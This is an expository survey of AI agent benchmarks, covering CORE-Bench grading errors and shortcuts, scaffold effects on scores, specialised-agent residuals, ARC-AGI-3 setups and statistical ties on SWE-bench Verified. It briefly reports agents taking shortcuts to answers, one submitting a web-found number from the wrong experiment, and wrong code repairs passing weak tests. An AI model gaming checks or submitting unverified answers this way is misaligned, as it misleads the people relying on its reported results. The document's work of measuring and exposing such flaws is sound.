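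Kapoor was unsure why, but offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

HAL had also run Opus 4.5 in a third scaffold, its Generalist Agent, which is meant for many kinds of task. Opus 4.5 solved only 33% of CORE-Bench with it, less than with CORE-Agent. The two general scaffolds therefore ranked first and last of the three.

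### Why the grading errors stayed hidden

When the developers built the benchmark, they ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any numerical answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the three results, and t is about 4.30 for three runs. If the runs give 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the grader accepts anything from about 0.86 to 0.96. But most of the code gives the same result every time, so s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value. The grader then rejects an answer that differs only in its last decimal place. In one task, the paper's code computes a value of 0.4929241, and the plot's legend rounds it to 0.493. Both are reasonable answers, but the grader can accept only one.

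A grading mistake like this matters only when an agent gives a correct answer. Suppose eight of 45 tasks have faulty grading. An agent able to solve 20% of the tasks would lose only one or two to faulty grading, out of about 37 failures, and probably nobody would notice. An agent able to solve 95% would lose seven or eight, most of its ten or so failures. This is roughly what happened with Opus 4.5, whose failures fell from ten to two after the corrections.

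Kapoor adds that Opus 4.5 often solved tasks in slightly different ways than the developers expected, which the grader was not built to handle. He concludes that automatic grading was good enough for about the first 80% of the benchmark, and that the rest needed manual checks.

Checking only the failures, though, can raise the score but never lower it. An agent may also get credit for an answer it found without reproducing anything, and somebody has to read the successful attempts to find such cases.

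### The corrected benchmark

In their June 2026 follow-up, Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' transcripts of both successful and failed attempts against written criteria. They then read every failed or flagged attempt themselves. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and possible shortcuts in 20.

| Problem | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the reference is the lowest |
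| Faulty or unclear question | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on a test dataset without naming the dataset |
| Faulty grading | 7 | A figure gives the result rounded and a text file gives it unrounded |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The task needs data from a dead web address |
| Shortcut | 20 | The agent can get the answer by counting rows in a file that came with the paper |

Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 had at least one of these problems. Some problems were subtle. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Another question had passed the original check because three manual runs gave the same answer, but two more runs showed that the answer varied by chance.

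Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks from CORE-Bench, edited 15 and added ten. The resulting version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks and also accepts small numerical differences and unrounded answers. Accuracy did not drop sharply, which suggests that shortcuts were not the main reason for the high scores on the original. The best agent solved all 39 tasks and five others solved 38. Claude Code with Opus 4.5, the agent that had "solved" the original, got 89.7%.

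They also assembled CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), a set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, to test whether agents had improved only on the original three fields. They ran twelve versions of Codex CLI on it, with different models and settings. Two versions solved every task, and the weakest solved 16.

Both sets now met the definition of saturation. Nadgir and colleagues showed this with the lenient default setting of Akhtar and colleagues' test, but the result also holds when every task counts in full. The top five are 2.6 points apart on v1.1, where a significant gap would be about 5 points, and 10.5 points apart on the OOD set, where a significant gap would be about 14.

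The OOD result is the weaker of the two. Even a perfect score on 19 tasks is compatible with a true accuracy of 83%. Nadgir and colleagues also removed five tasks and regraded one after examining the failures of the same twelve agents whose scores they report. These tasks were faulty, but a faulty task that the agents passed would have been more likely to stay in. The result is still good evidence that the agents' ability extends beyond the original fields, but it is not a reliable measure of their accuracy.

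### CORE-Agent's best and worst results

CORE-Agent, the specialised scaffold that Claude Code had supposedly made obsolete, was the agent that solved all 39 tasks of v1.1, running Opus 4.6. It also had the worst result, with GPT-5.4. OpenCode, the third scaffold in the table, is an open-source tool for general-purpose coding.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Its maker's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
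| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | 84.6% |

CORE-Agent's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because it had five hours for each task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures across its two models were timeouts, including one where Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer but ran out of time before submitting it. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved only three fewer tasks than CORE-Agent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.25) even if the time limits had been equal.

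GPT-5.4 does perform worse in CORE-Agent than in Codex CLI. At the same reasoning setting, it solved 17 tasks in Codex CLI that it failed in CORE-Agent, and none the other way around. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about once in 65,000 trials. The time limit can't explain the difference, because CORE-Agent had more time. GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved each of them in at least one other scaffold, so the tasks weren't beyond its ability.

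The transcripts suggest that GPT-5.4 gave up on the proper method too early when running in CORE-Agent. In one task, the links to the paper's data pointed to a folder that did not exist, so GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6, in the same scaffold, replaced similarly broken links and got the right answer. In another task, GPT-5.4's output formatting made CORE-Agent stop before the analysis had run. GPT-5.4 averaged about 36 messages in CORE-Agent whether it succeeded or failed, while Codex CLI needed about 75 for the tasks it solved after CORE-Agent had failed them. CORE-Agent's 51.3% therefore largely reflects how badly this model and this scaffold worked together.

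Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points on the original benchmark, but by only 8 points, or three tasks, on v1.1. The December grading corrections can explain only part of this difference. Even if CORE-Agent had gained all eight regraded tasks, it would have reached 27 of 44, or 61%, below the 82% it scored on v1.1. The new mix of tasks and the longer time limit may explain some of the rest.

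So the case does not show that general scaffolds beat specialised ones, because the result depends on the general scaffold, the model and even the software version. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher on v1.1 in one release of Codex CLI than in a later one, which tended to stop much sooner. CORE-Agent was also only fairly lightly specialised. It was built on top of a general agent in a few days, so its results are a poor guide to what a specialised tool could do after years of development.

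The case supports the developers' 2024 guess. CORE-Agent's changes roughly tripled GPT-4o's score, but by 2026 several agents could solve nearly every task without benchmark-specific help. A strong model in a suitable coding scaffold is enough for this kind of work.

### Are models tuned to their makers' scaffolds?

Kapoor's second hypothesis is that detailed instructions hold strong models back. This does not fit well with the perfect score that Opus 4.6, a stronger model than Opus 4.5, achieved with CORE-Agent, but it could still be true of particular models.

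The first hypothesis, tuning, is at least plausible. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed HAL's data, point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude. Outside developers cannot do the same. But the researchers say they cannot tell from their analysis whether Anthropic already benefits from this.

Direct evidence shows that training can tie a model to a scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on data from the OpenHands scaffold did well in it but much worse in others. The same models without this fine-tuning did not show the effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) puts the loss at up to 29 points. These findings do not establish that such tuning explains any particular commercial model's scores.

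If tuning were the main reason for Opus 4.5's jump, the model should also do better in Claude Code on other tests. The evidence for this is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, of 55.4% in Claude Code and 45.9% in a standard scaffold. But *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found no advantage. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a very simple loop, and resampled the results many times. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of them.

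METR's wrappers for the two commercial scaffolds were somewhat rough, and METR tested the ordinary GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI made for Codex. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the result, so a token shortage is an unlikely explanation.

Liu and Han ran the most careful test with a recent model, comparing Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, mini-SWE-agent solved 37, and OpenCode solved 38. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their intervals for the lead ran from roughly 0 to 4 points. DeepSeek's own scaffold gave its model no visible advantage either.

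Liu and Han used only 45 tasks, so they could have missed a fairly large difference, and all three scaffolds were probably designed more for repairing software than for rerunning old research code. Even so, a home advantage of a few points would explain only a small part of a 36-point gap. A poor match between Opus 4.5 and HAL's scaffolds seems a more likely cause. CORE-Agent and the Generalist Agent, in which the model did even worse, were both built on smolagents, so the problem may have come from smolagents and had little to do with specialisation.

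HAL was designed on the assumption that one standard scaffold would be fair to every model. After the December result, Kapoor wrote that the team was considering a different approach, including searching for scaffolds that work well with specific models.

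## How much a specialised tool still adds

On CORE-Bench, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.1. The value of a specialised scaffold thus depends on the model inside it, so a fair estimate needs the same model on both sides. The residual is the specialised agent's score minus that of a general-purpose coding agent running the same model:

residual = score(specialised scaffold, model M) − score(general-purpose scaffold, model M)

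A residual of +10 means the specialised scaffold solved ten more tasks per hundred than the general-purpose agent, and a negative residual means it solved fewer.

### 104 web-security tasks

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) calculates residuals on XBOW, a benchmark of 104 web-security exercises. An agent solves an exercise by returning a secret string, which the researchers changed for every run. They ran Codex CLI, without any security-specific additions, through the whole set twice with each model. They then compared its average score with the developers' published scores for two specialised agents, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2.

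| Model | Specialised agent | Published score | Plain Codex, average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MAPTA | 76.9% | 67.3% | +9.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT V2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | +5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | – | 92.3% | – |

MAPTA leads Codex by ten tasks with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2 leads it by about five with GPT-5.2. Some of this could be luck, because Codex's own results varied a good deal between passes. With GPT-5 it solved 70 tasks in each pass but only 59 in both, so 22 tasks were solved in one pass and not the other. If the specialised agents vary about as much, run-to-run variation alone gives the leads a standard error of roughly 4 points with GPT-5 and 3.5 with GPT-5.2. MAPTA's lead is about 2.5 times its standard error and is probably real, but PentestGPT V2's is only about 1.5 times its standard error and may be due to chance.

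Dhakal and colleagues suggest treating a residual of up to 5 points as practically a tie, 5 to 15 as a sign that the specialised design may help, and more than 15 as a substantial advantage. These cut-offs are too fine for a test of only 104 tasks. PentestGPT V2 just misses a tie, but its 85% is probably rounded. If it stands for 88 tasks in a single run, the residual is 4.8, which would count as a tie.

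The fall in the residual from 9.6 to 5.2 percentage points is weak evidence that better models need specialised scaffolds less, because the two figures belong to different specialised agents and the second had fewer tasks left to win. With GPT-5, Codex failed 32.7% of the tasks, and MAPTA's residual equals 29% of those failures. With GPT-5.2, Codex failed 20.2%, and PentestGPT V2's residual equals 26% of them. Relative to the number of tasks Codex failed, the two designs helped about equally.

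In a separate test with GPT-5, the researchers specialised Codex only by adding security instructions to its prompt. The average score fell from 67.3% to 58.7% with one set of instructions and to 61.5% with another, and both versions cost more to run. Two passes are too few to show that the instructions did harm, but there was no sign that they helped. A developer would need to test the agent without a carefully written prompt before crediting that prompt for a high score.

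Dhakal and colleagues list several reasons for caution about the residuals:

- They did not rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2, whose developers had used their own budgets and reasoning settings.
- About 40 of the exercises needed repairs before they would run, so the set is not identical to the one the other developers used.
- The exercises are public. New secret strings stop a model from repeating a memorised answer, but it may still have learned how an exercise works.
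- Codex is OpenAI's own scaffold, and all the models came from OpenAI.

They also caution that, when comparing models, they gave each newer model a higher spending limit ($0.75 per task, then $1.50, then $5) and ran the models one after another instead of in random order. The higher limit explains little of GPT-5.5's result, though, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each, more than GPT-5 solved in its two passes combined.

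### From a tie to "it adds nothing"

Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 92.3%, slightly more than the 91% that PentestGPT V2's developers had reported with Opus 4.5. It is tempting to conclude that if a plain agent matches the specialised one, the specialised part adds nothing. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Both agents run the same model.
2. Both have the same budget and the same number of attempts.
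3. The benchmark leaves room for an advantage to show.
4. The score covers everything the specialised part is meant to improve.
5. The general-purpose agent has no special help of its own.

The comparison of 92.3% with 91% already fails on the model. Nobody ran PentestGPT V2 with GPT-5.5, so its score with that model could be higher or lower than 92.3%. The figures for GPT-5.2 show how misleading a mixed comparison can be. PentestGPT V2 with GPT-5.2 is 7.3 points behind Codex with GPT-5.5. That difference consists of a 5.2-point advantage for the specialised scaffold and a 12.5-point gain from the newer model:

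85.0 − 92.3 = (85.0 − 79.8) − (92.3 − 79.8) = 5.2 − 12.5 = −7.3

A reader who saw only the −7.3 would think that the specialised scaffold did harm.

Two tools can also appear tied because one had more attempts. Codex with GPT-5 solved 81 tasks in at least one of its two passes, one more than MAPTA's published 80. With GPT-5.2, the two passes together solved 88.5%, also above MAPTA's score. These combined totals are useful to someone who can run every task twice, since a returned secret string proves that an attempt worked. But the second pass added 11 tasks to Codex's total with GPT-5, and a second pass would probably have added some to MAPTA's too. Codex's two passes also cost $55, against $21 for MAPTA's whole run. Dhakal and colleagues leave the combined totals out of the residual.

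A specialised tool has little room to outperform a general-purpose agent that already scores near the ceiling. Codex with GPT-5.5 failed eight of the 104 tasks in each pass, so even a perfect specialised agent could score at most 7.7 percentage points higher. A tie at this level does not rule out that a specialised scaffold halves the number of failures.

A specialised tool may also save money, which the benchmark score doesn't measure. MAPTA cost $0.21 per task with GPT-5, and Codex cost $0.27. Per solved task, MAPTA was about a third cheaper. Failed attempts account for much of Codex's cost, averaging $0.51 each against $0.15 for successes, so a scaffold that stops failing attempts early can save money even if it solves no additional tasks. PentestGPT V2 had a median cost of $0.18 per task, against a mean of $0.49 for Codex with GPT-5.2. A few expensive failures can raise a mean far above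 the median, so the true difference is probably smaller than $0.31.

If all five premises hold, a residual near zero supports the narrower conclusion that the specialised scaffold doesn't raise the score on this benchmark with this model. The fifth premise is the hardest to check, because general-purpose agents contain a lot of engineering too.

### How plain is a plain agent?

OpenAI develops Codex for its own models, and Anthropic develops Claude Code for its own. A residual therefore compares the benefit of tailoring a tool to one field with the benefit of tailoring an agent to one family of models. A residual of zero would mean that the two benefits were about equal.

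METR's February 2026 comparison found no significant difference between the companies' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and scaffolds that METR had not tuned to any model family. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a plain loop, and Codex with the more elaborate Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals so that the scaffold can carry out the best one. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two seemed stronger for that model.

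One likely reason for the result is that companies design these products for users who check in on the work, and METR's tasks have no such user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Some behaviours that a commercial scaffold encourages may be useless or harmful in a test.

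Dhakal and colleagues found larger differences between general-purpose agents. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 tasks in its first pass, while OpenCode solved 57 and Pi, another open-source coding agent, solved 58. Both gaps were statistically significant. Codex also spent about 2.3 times as much per pass, because the other two gave up sooner on many tasks, so the gap may owe more to persistence than to tuning. Either way, it makes a great difference to the residual:

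| General-purpose agent, with GPT-5 | Average score | MAPTA's residual |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 67.3% | +9.6 |
| OpenCode | 53.4% | +23.6 |
| Pi | 50.0% | +26.9 |

The same published result could count as a modest advantage or a very large one, depending on which of the three it is compared with. Dhakal and colleagues used the strongest, which is the right choice for testing whether a specialised design is worth building. A developer who wants to advertise a specialised agent has a reason to choose a weaker one.

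### The 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds can still matter for recent models, although METR's result might suggest otherwise. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one.

The benchmark consists of small turn-based games. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. An agent that forgets what it has learned will therefore do badly, even if it reasons well about each move.

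The standard setup made forgetting likely, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act. The setup discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

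ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then built a similar option called the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra on games that are not public, at several levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, Provider Adapter |
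|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the model did better with no reasoning than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard setup, and it cost less. The bottom row shows that the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning turned off, when the model presumably had little private reasoning to keep. Better handling of the long history may therefore account for much of the gain.

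None of the 30-point gap can be attributed to specialised tools. The adapter contains nothing about puzzles or games, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, while the standard setup lacks things that an ordinary coding agent has. The gap is therefore strong evidence that a scaffold can hold a good model back, but it provides very little evidence about the value of specialised tools.

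Both setups are reasonable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, in reply to OpenAI, defended the standard one as the fairer basis for comparing companies. ARC Prize also argues that a future general intelligence should manage with such an interface. OpenAI replies that people use its models with these settings turned on, so a test without them measures a product that nobody uses. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

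The choice of setup also affects the ranking. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* page puts Astra ahead, at 100% to 97.7%, presumably because both figures come from adapted runs. On the standard setup, scores rose about 55 points between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 in September. The *Results* page shows a rise of 92 points, from 7.8% to 99.95%, because only the July score comes from the standard setup.

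*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, a specialised scaffold for this benchmark. Schema makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 95.4% on the public games, 57 percentage points more than OpenAI got from the same model with its two settings.

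Those 57 points probably overstate how much the specialised tool still adds. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. OpenAI's version also had no tool for running code, so it was not a full coding agent. But code execution alone did not guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OpenClaw, a general agent with memory and code execution, at 5.2%, though that was in May, before Sol was available. Schema's approach very likely did help Sol a great deal.

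By September, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and no scaffolding for games, which left little room for a specialised tool to do better. Those scores are for different games from Schema's, so the comparison is rough, but a specialised scaffold's large lead seems to have lasted only weeks. ARC Prize also describes a prize-winning entry, based on a much weaker open model, whose best score came from a run with all its extra components turned off.

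### Scientific visualisation: from −45 to +25

Ai and colleagues avoided two weaknesses of the web-security study by running the specialised agents themselves and using the same two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, throughout. The 108 cases in *SciVisAgentBench* fall into five groups, and they ran every agent three times. For most cases, a language model graded the agent's image against a list of criteria, using an expert's image as a reference.

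The table gives residuals calculated from their overall scores. The general-purpose agent is Claude Code for Sonnet 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5.2. The numbers of cases are calculated from the published success rates.

| Group | Cases | Specialised agent | Residual, Sonnet 4.5 | Residual, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaView | 48 | ChatVis | −25.2 | −29.4 |
| Molecules | 13 | GMX-VMD-MCP | −1.2 | −16.6 |
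| Bioimages | 11 | BioImage-Agent | +4.8 | +24.8 |
| Topology | 9 | TopoPilot | −13.2 | −45.3 |
| Identifying objects | 27 | ParaView-MCP | +0.7 | −16.6 |

Most of the groups are too small for precise conclusions, but the ParaView result is solid. It comes from the largest group, it holds for both models, and a second specialised agent, ParaView-MCP, did even worse than ChatVis. Two of the researchers work for Anthropic and the judge was an Anthropic model, but the judge did not cause the gap. A direct measure of image similarity, which counts unfinished cases against an agent, gave 0.92 for both general-purpose agents and at most 0.54 for the specialised ones.

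The general-purpose agents used far more computation to reach their results. Over the whole ParaView group, Claude Code processed 39.5 million input tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process), while ChatVis with the same model processed 117,000. This ratio of more than 300 exaggerates the difference in cost. An agent resends its growing history at every step, and Ai and colleagues counted that text in full each time, but providers usually charge much less for text they have just processed. For output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, the ratio was about 2.8.

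ChatVis was thus more specialised but also much less persistent than a general-purpose agent, which gets many chances to read an error message and try again. About half of ChatVis's runs ended in an error. The residual of −25 shows that ChatVis is a poor choice for these tasks if accuracy matters, but not that knowledge of ParaView is worthless, since a specialised scaffold with the same freedom to retry might have done well.

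In the bioimage group, BioImage-Agent did better and used fewer tokens. Its ready-made tools for napari, a program for viewing microscope images, covered most of what the cases required. With GPT-5.2 it scored 66.7, against 41.9 for Codex, and used about an eleventh as much input text. Codex's knowledge of the installed version of napari was limited, and it sometimes captured the entire napari window instead of the image. With Sonnet 4.5, BioImage-Agent's lead was smaller than the variation between runs, and Claude Code produced an acceptable result in 70% of attempts, against 64% for BioImage-Agent.

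Ai and colleagues gave the general-purpose agents the programs but no manuals, written skills or internet access. This keeps the comparison clean, but it also means that part of BioImage-Agent's advantage is knowledge that Codex could otherwise have found in the documentation. The researchers consider general-purpose agents with added domain skills a promising combination. If a few pages of instructions would let such an agent match BioImage-Agent, a developer may not need to build a separate one.

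### Programs that run but give the wrong result

On the ParaView cases, 97.9% of Claude Code's runs and 95.1% of Codex's finished without an execution error, but their overall scores were only 62.6 and 60.2. Both agents were much better at running a program without errors than at producing the right picture. Some images lacked the lines that show the direction of a flow, and others had the wrong colours. The overall score gives credit for partly correct images, so a score near 60 does not mean that 40% of the images were useless.

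Ivanov and colleagues found the same weakness in their simple coding agent when it worked in the business software Odoo. They tested it on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. On the ten easy ones, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest vendor, it reliably scored above 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then wrote scenarios with at least five decisions and five constraints. At medium difficulty, the agent's plans usually worked but cost more than necessary. On the hardest scenarios, it failed to meet the constraints.

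Many of these failures had little to do with programming ability. In two scenarios, the agent's code ran correctly but the agent still failed. In the first, it had to dispose of water-damaged circuit boards. It assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge, searched the database for a fridge that did not exist, and concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away. In the second, it approved separate days of holiday although the policy required consecutive ones.

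Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback an agent gets. A misspelled field name causes an immediate error, which the agent can correct, but a plan that breaks company policy usually causes none. An agent that learned to program by making tests pass may treat the job as finished once its script runs.

This suggests that specialised tools are most likely to keep a positive residual through checks that turn silent mistakes into error messages. For example, a holiday-booking tool that rejects separate days would give the agent an error message, as a misspelled field name does. The evidence is indirect because Ivanov and colleagues did not test a specialised agent. Newer models may also make fewer such mistakes without help. Each check covers only the mistake its developer thought of, so the holiday tool would not have prevented the mistake with the fridge.

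## Telling mastered tasks from a failing measurement

Tied scores at the top of a leaderboard can mean that agents have mastered the tasks, but a faulty or imprecise benchmark also produces ties. The table lists five causes, with the sign of each and a way to test for it.

| Cause of the tie | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have mastered the tasks | Scores are close to the highest that anyone can show to be possible | Read the remaining failures and see whether the agent or the task was at fault |
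| The benchmark has too few tasks | Gaps are smaller than the noise, though scores are well below the ceiling | Calculate the smallest detectable gap, then add tasks or attempts |
| The verifier makes mistakes | Sensible answers fail, or wrong ones pass | Ask experts to review failures, and run stronger tests on the answers that passed |
| Models saw the answers in training | Agents supply details that the task never mentions | Probe models for memorised answers, and try tasks written after their training |
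| Progress has halted | New models stop gaining although solvable tasks remain | Try the newest models, on this benchmark and on others |

More than one cause can apply to the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python repairs, is the best case to study because its maintainers publish each submitted agent's result on every task, so outsiders can run several of these checks.

### Grouping agents into tiers

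A tier is a group of agents that a benchmark cannot separate statistically. To build tiers, an analyst sorts the agents by score and makes the best one the leader of the first tier. The next agents join that tier in order until one is significantly worse than the leader. That agent becomes the leader of the second tier, and the process repeats down the list.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made these comparisons with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 tasks, 378 of them in common, so each solved 18 that the other failed. If the two agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved any of those 36 tasks, and 18–18 is the most likely split. A significant difference at the 5% level would take a split of at least 25–11, a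 lead of 14 tasks or 2.8 percentage points.

Neighbours further down the list are no easier to tell apart. In the top 30, the total scores of a typical pair of neighbours differ by one task, but their results differ on about 60 tasks. None of the 29 pairs differs significantly in total score.

The size of a tier depends on how much evidence the analyst requires to separate two agents. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, so some pairs will look different by chance, and an analyst can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. Liu and colleagues get three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 agents without a correction, and two tiers of 19 and 11 with one. Dong and colleagues, who used the leaderboard from a month later, shuffled the agents' names within each task to measure how large the differences become by chance. Their method limits the risk of even one false split to 5% and puts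 23 of the top 30 agents in the first tier.

The first tier thus has 8, 19 or 23 members on nearly the same data. A tier includes every agent that cannot be shown from the data to be worse than the leader, so a more cautious method gives a longer list. Agents in the same tier are not necessarily equally good.

### From three tiers to one

In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers, according to Dong and colleagues. Since March 2025 the top ten have formed one or two tiers. In September 2026 they spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier.

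Dong and colleagues argue that their test is not weak. It has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, and when they ran it on ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart, it put each in its own tier. But the top ten of 2026 all fall within 3.6 points, so the test could easily miss real differences among them. The single-tier result is also unstable, because the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time when Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks.

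Gaps too small for the benchmark to detect indicate that it has too few tasks, but detecting them here would take many more. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbouring agents near the top would take 52 times as many tasks of the same kind, or about 26,000. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, they could separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. But those agents' scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, so the wide gaps probably helped as much as the extra tasks.

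Dropping the tasks on which the leading agents all agree does not help to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 using only the 209 tasks that some of the top 20 solved and others failed. The spread of the scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which two agents disagree, so removing the others adds no information.

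The ranking also depends on which software projects the tasks come from. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) rescored the top ten agents so that every project counted equally, however many tasks it had contributed. The gap between agents changed by at least one point in 38 of the 45 pairs, and by at least five points in seven. With two points as the threshold for a difference that matters in practice, only five pairs had a stable order, and there was too little data to settle the order of 39 others.

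### Room above the best score

Dong and colleagues also found that at least one of the top ten agents solved 91% of the tasks. Each of these tasks can be passed, so the highest possible score was at least 91%, about 12 points above the best agent's. A better agent could have broken the tie on the same 500 tasks, so the tie did not show that agents had mastered them. The limit may be somewhat lower if weak tests accepted some wrong answers.

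Liu and colleagues read much the same data differently. They emphasise how much the leaders have in common: all ten solved 285 tasks, none solved 51, and only the remaining 164 distinguish them at all. They also calculate a nesting coefficient, the share of the weaker agent's solved tasks that the stronger agent solved too. If A and B are the sets of tasks that the stronger and weaker agents solved, it is

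cov(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Among agents that solved at least 370 tasks, the median is 0.935. It would be 0.774 if each agent's successes were randomly distributed across tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that coding agents have converged and that combining several of them would gain little.

Exceeding the random baseline is only weak evidence of convergence. Some tasks are easier than others, so any two competent agents will share more successes than chance predicts, however differently they work. Even the weakest agents in the study have a nesting of 0.712, against a baseline of 0.370.

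In Liu and colleagues' count, the top ten agents together solved 449 tasks, 53 more than the best agent alone. That is a modest addition to the best agent's 396, but it is about half of the 104 tasks that agent failed. The 91% is good evidence that more tasks could be solved, but weak evidence that the agents have different strengths, because a single agent also solves more tasks when it gets several attempts, as Devstral-2 did.

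Progress had not really stopped for some other reason either, though in February 2026 it looked as if it might have, because the best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview. The summary *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and that the gain remained after strict filtering for memorised answers.

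This result never reached the official leaderboard that both studies analysed. When Liu and colleagues retrieved the leaderboard in July 2026, it held only entries from 2023 to 2025. The tie of September 2026 is therefore mostly among agents of the previous year, and it gives little evidence about whether SWE-bench Verified could have distinguished between the best agents of 2026.

### Wrong answers that pass

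A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and finding each kind of mistake requires a different search.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for coding tasks in two stages to find wrong repairs that had passed. First, they identified lines of code that the repair affects but the tests never run, and had a language model write tests for them. Then a language model wrote deliberately wrong repairs that still passed, and further tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing repairs by the top 30 agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

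In one task, the agent has to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password must be text, so the reference repair converts it. The original test only uses a password that is already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion passed. A new test uses other types of password, and those repairs fail it.

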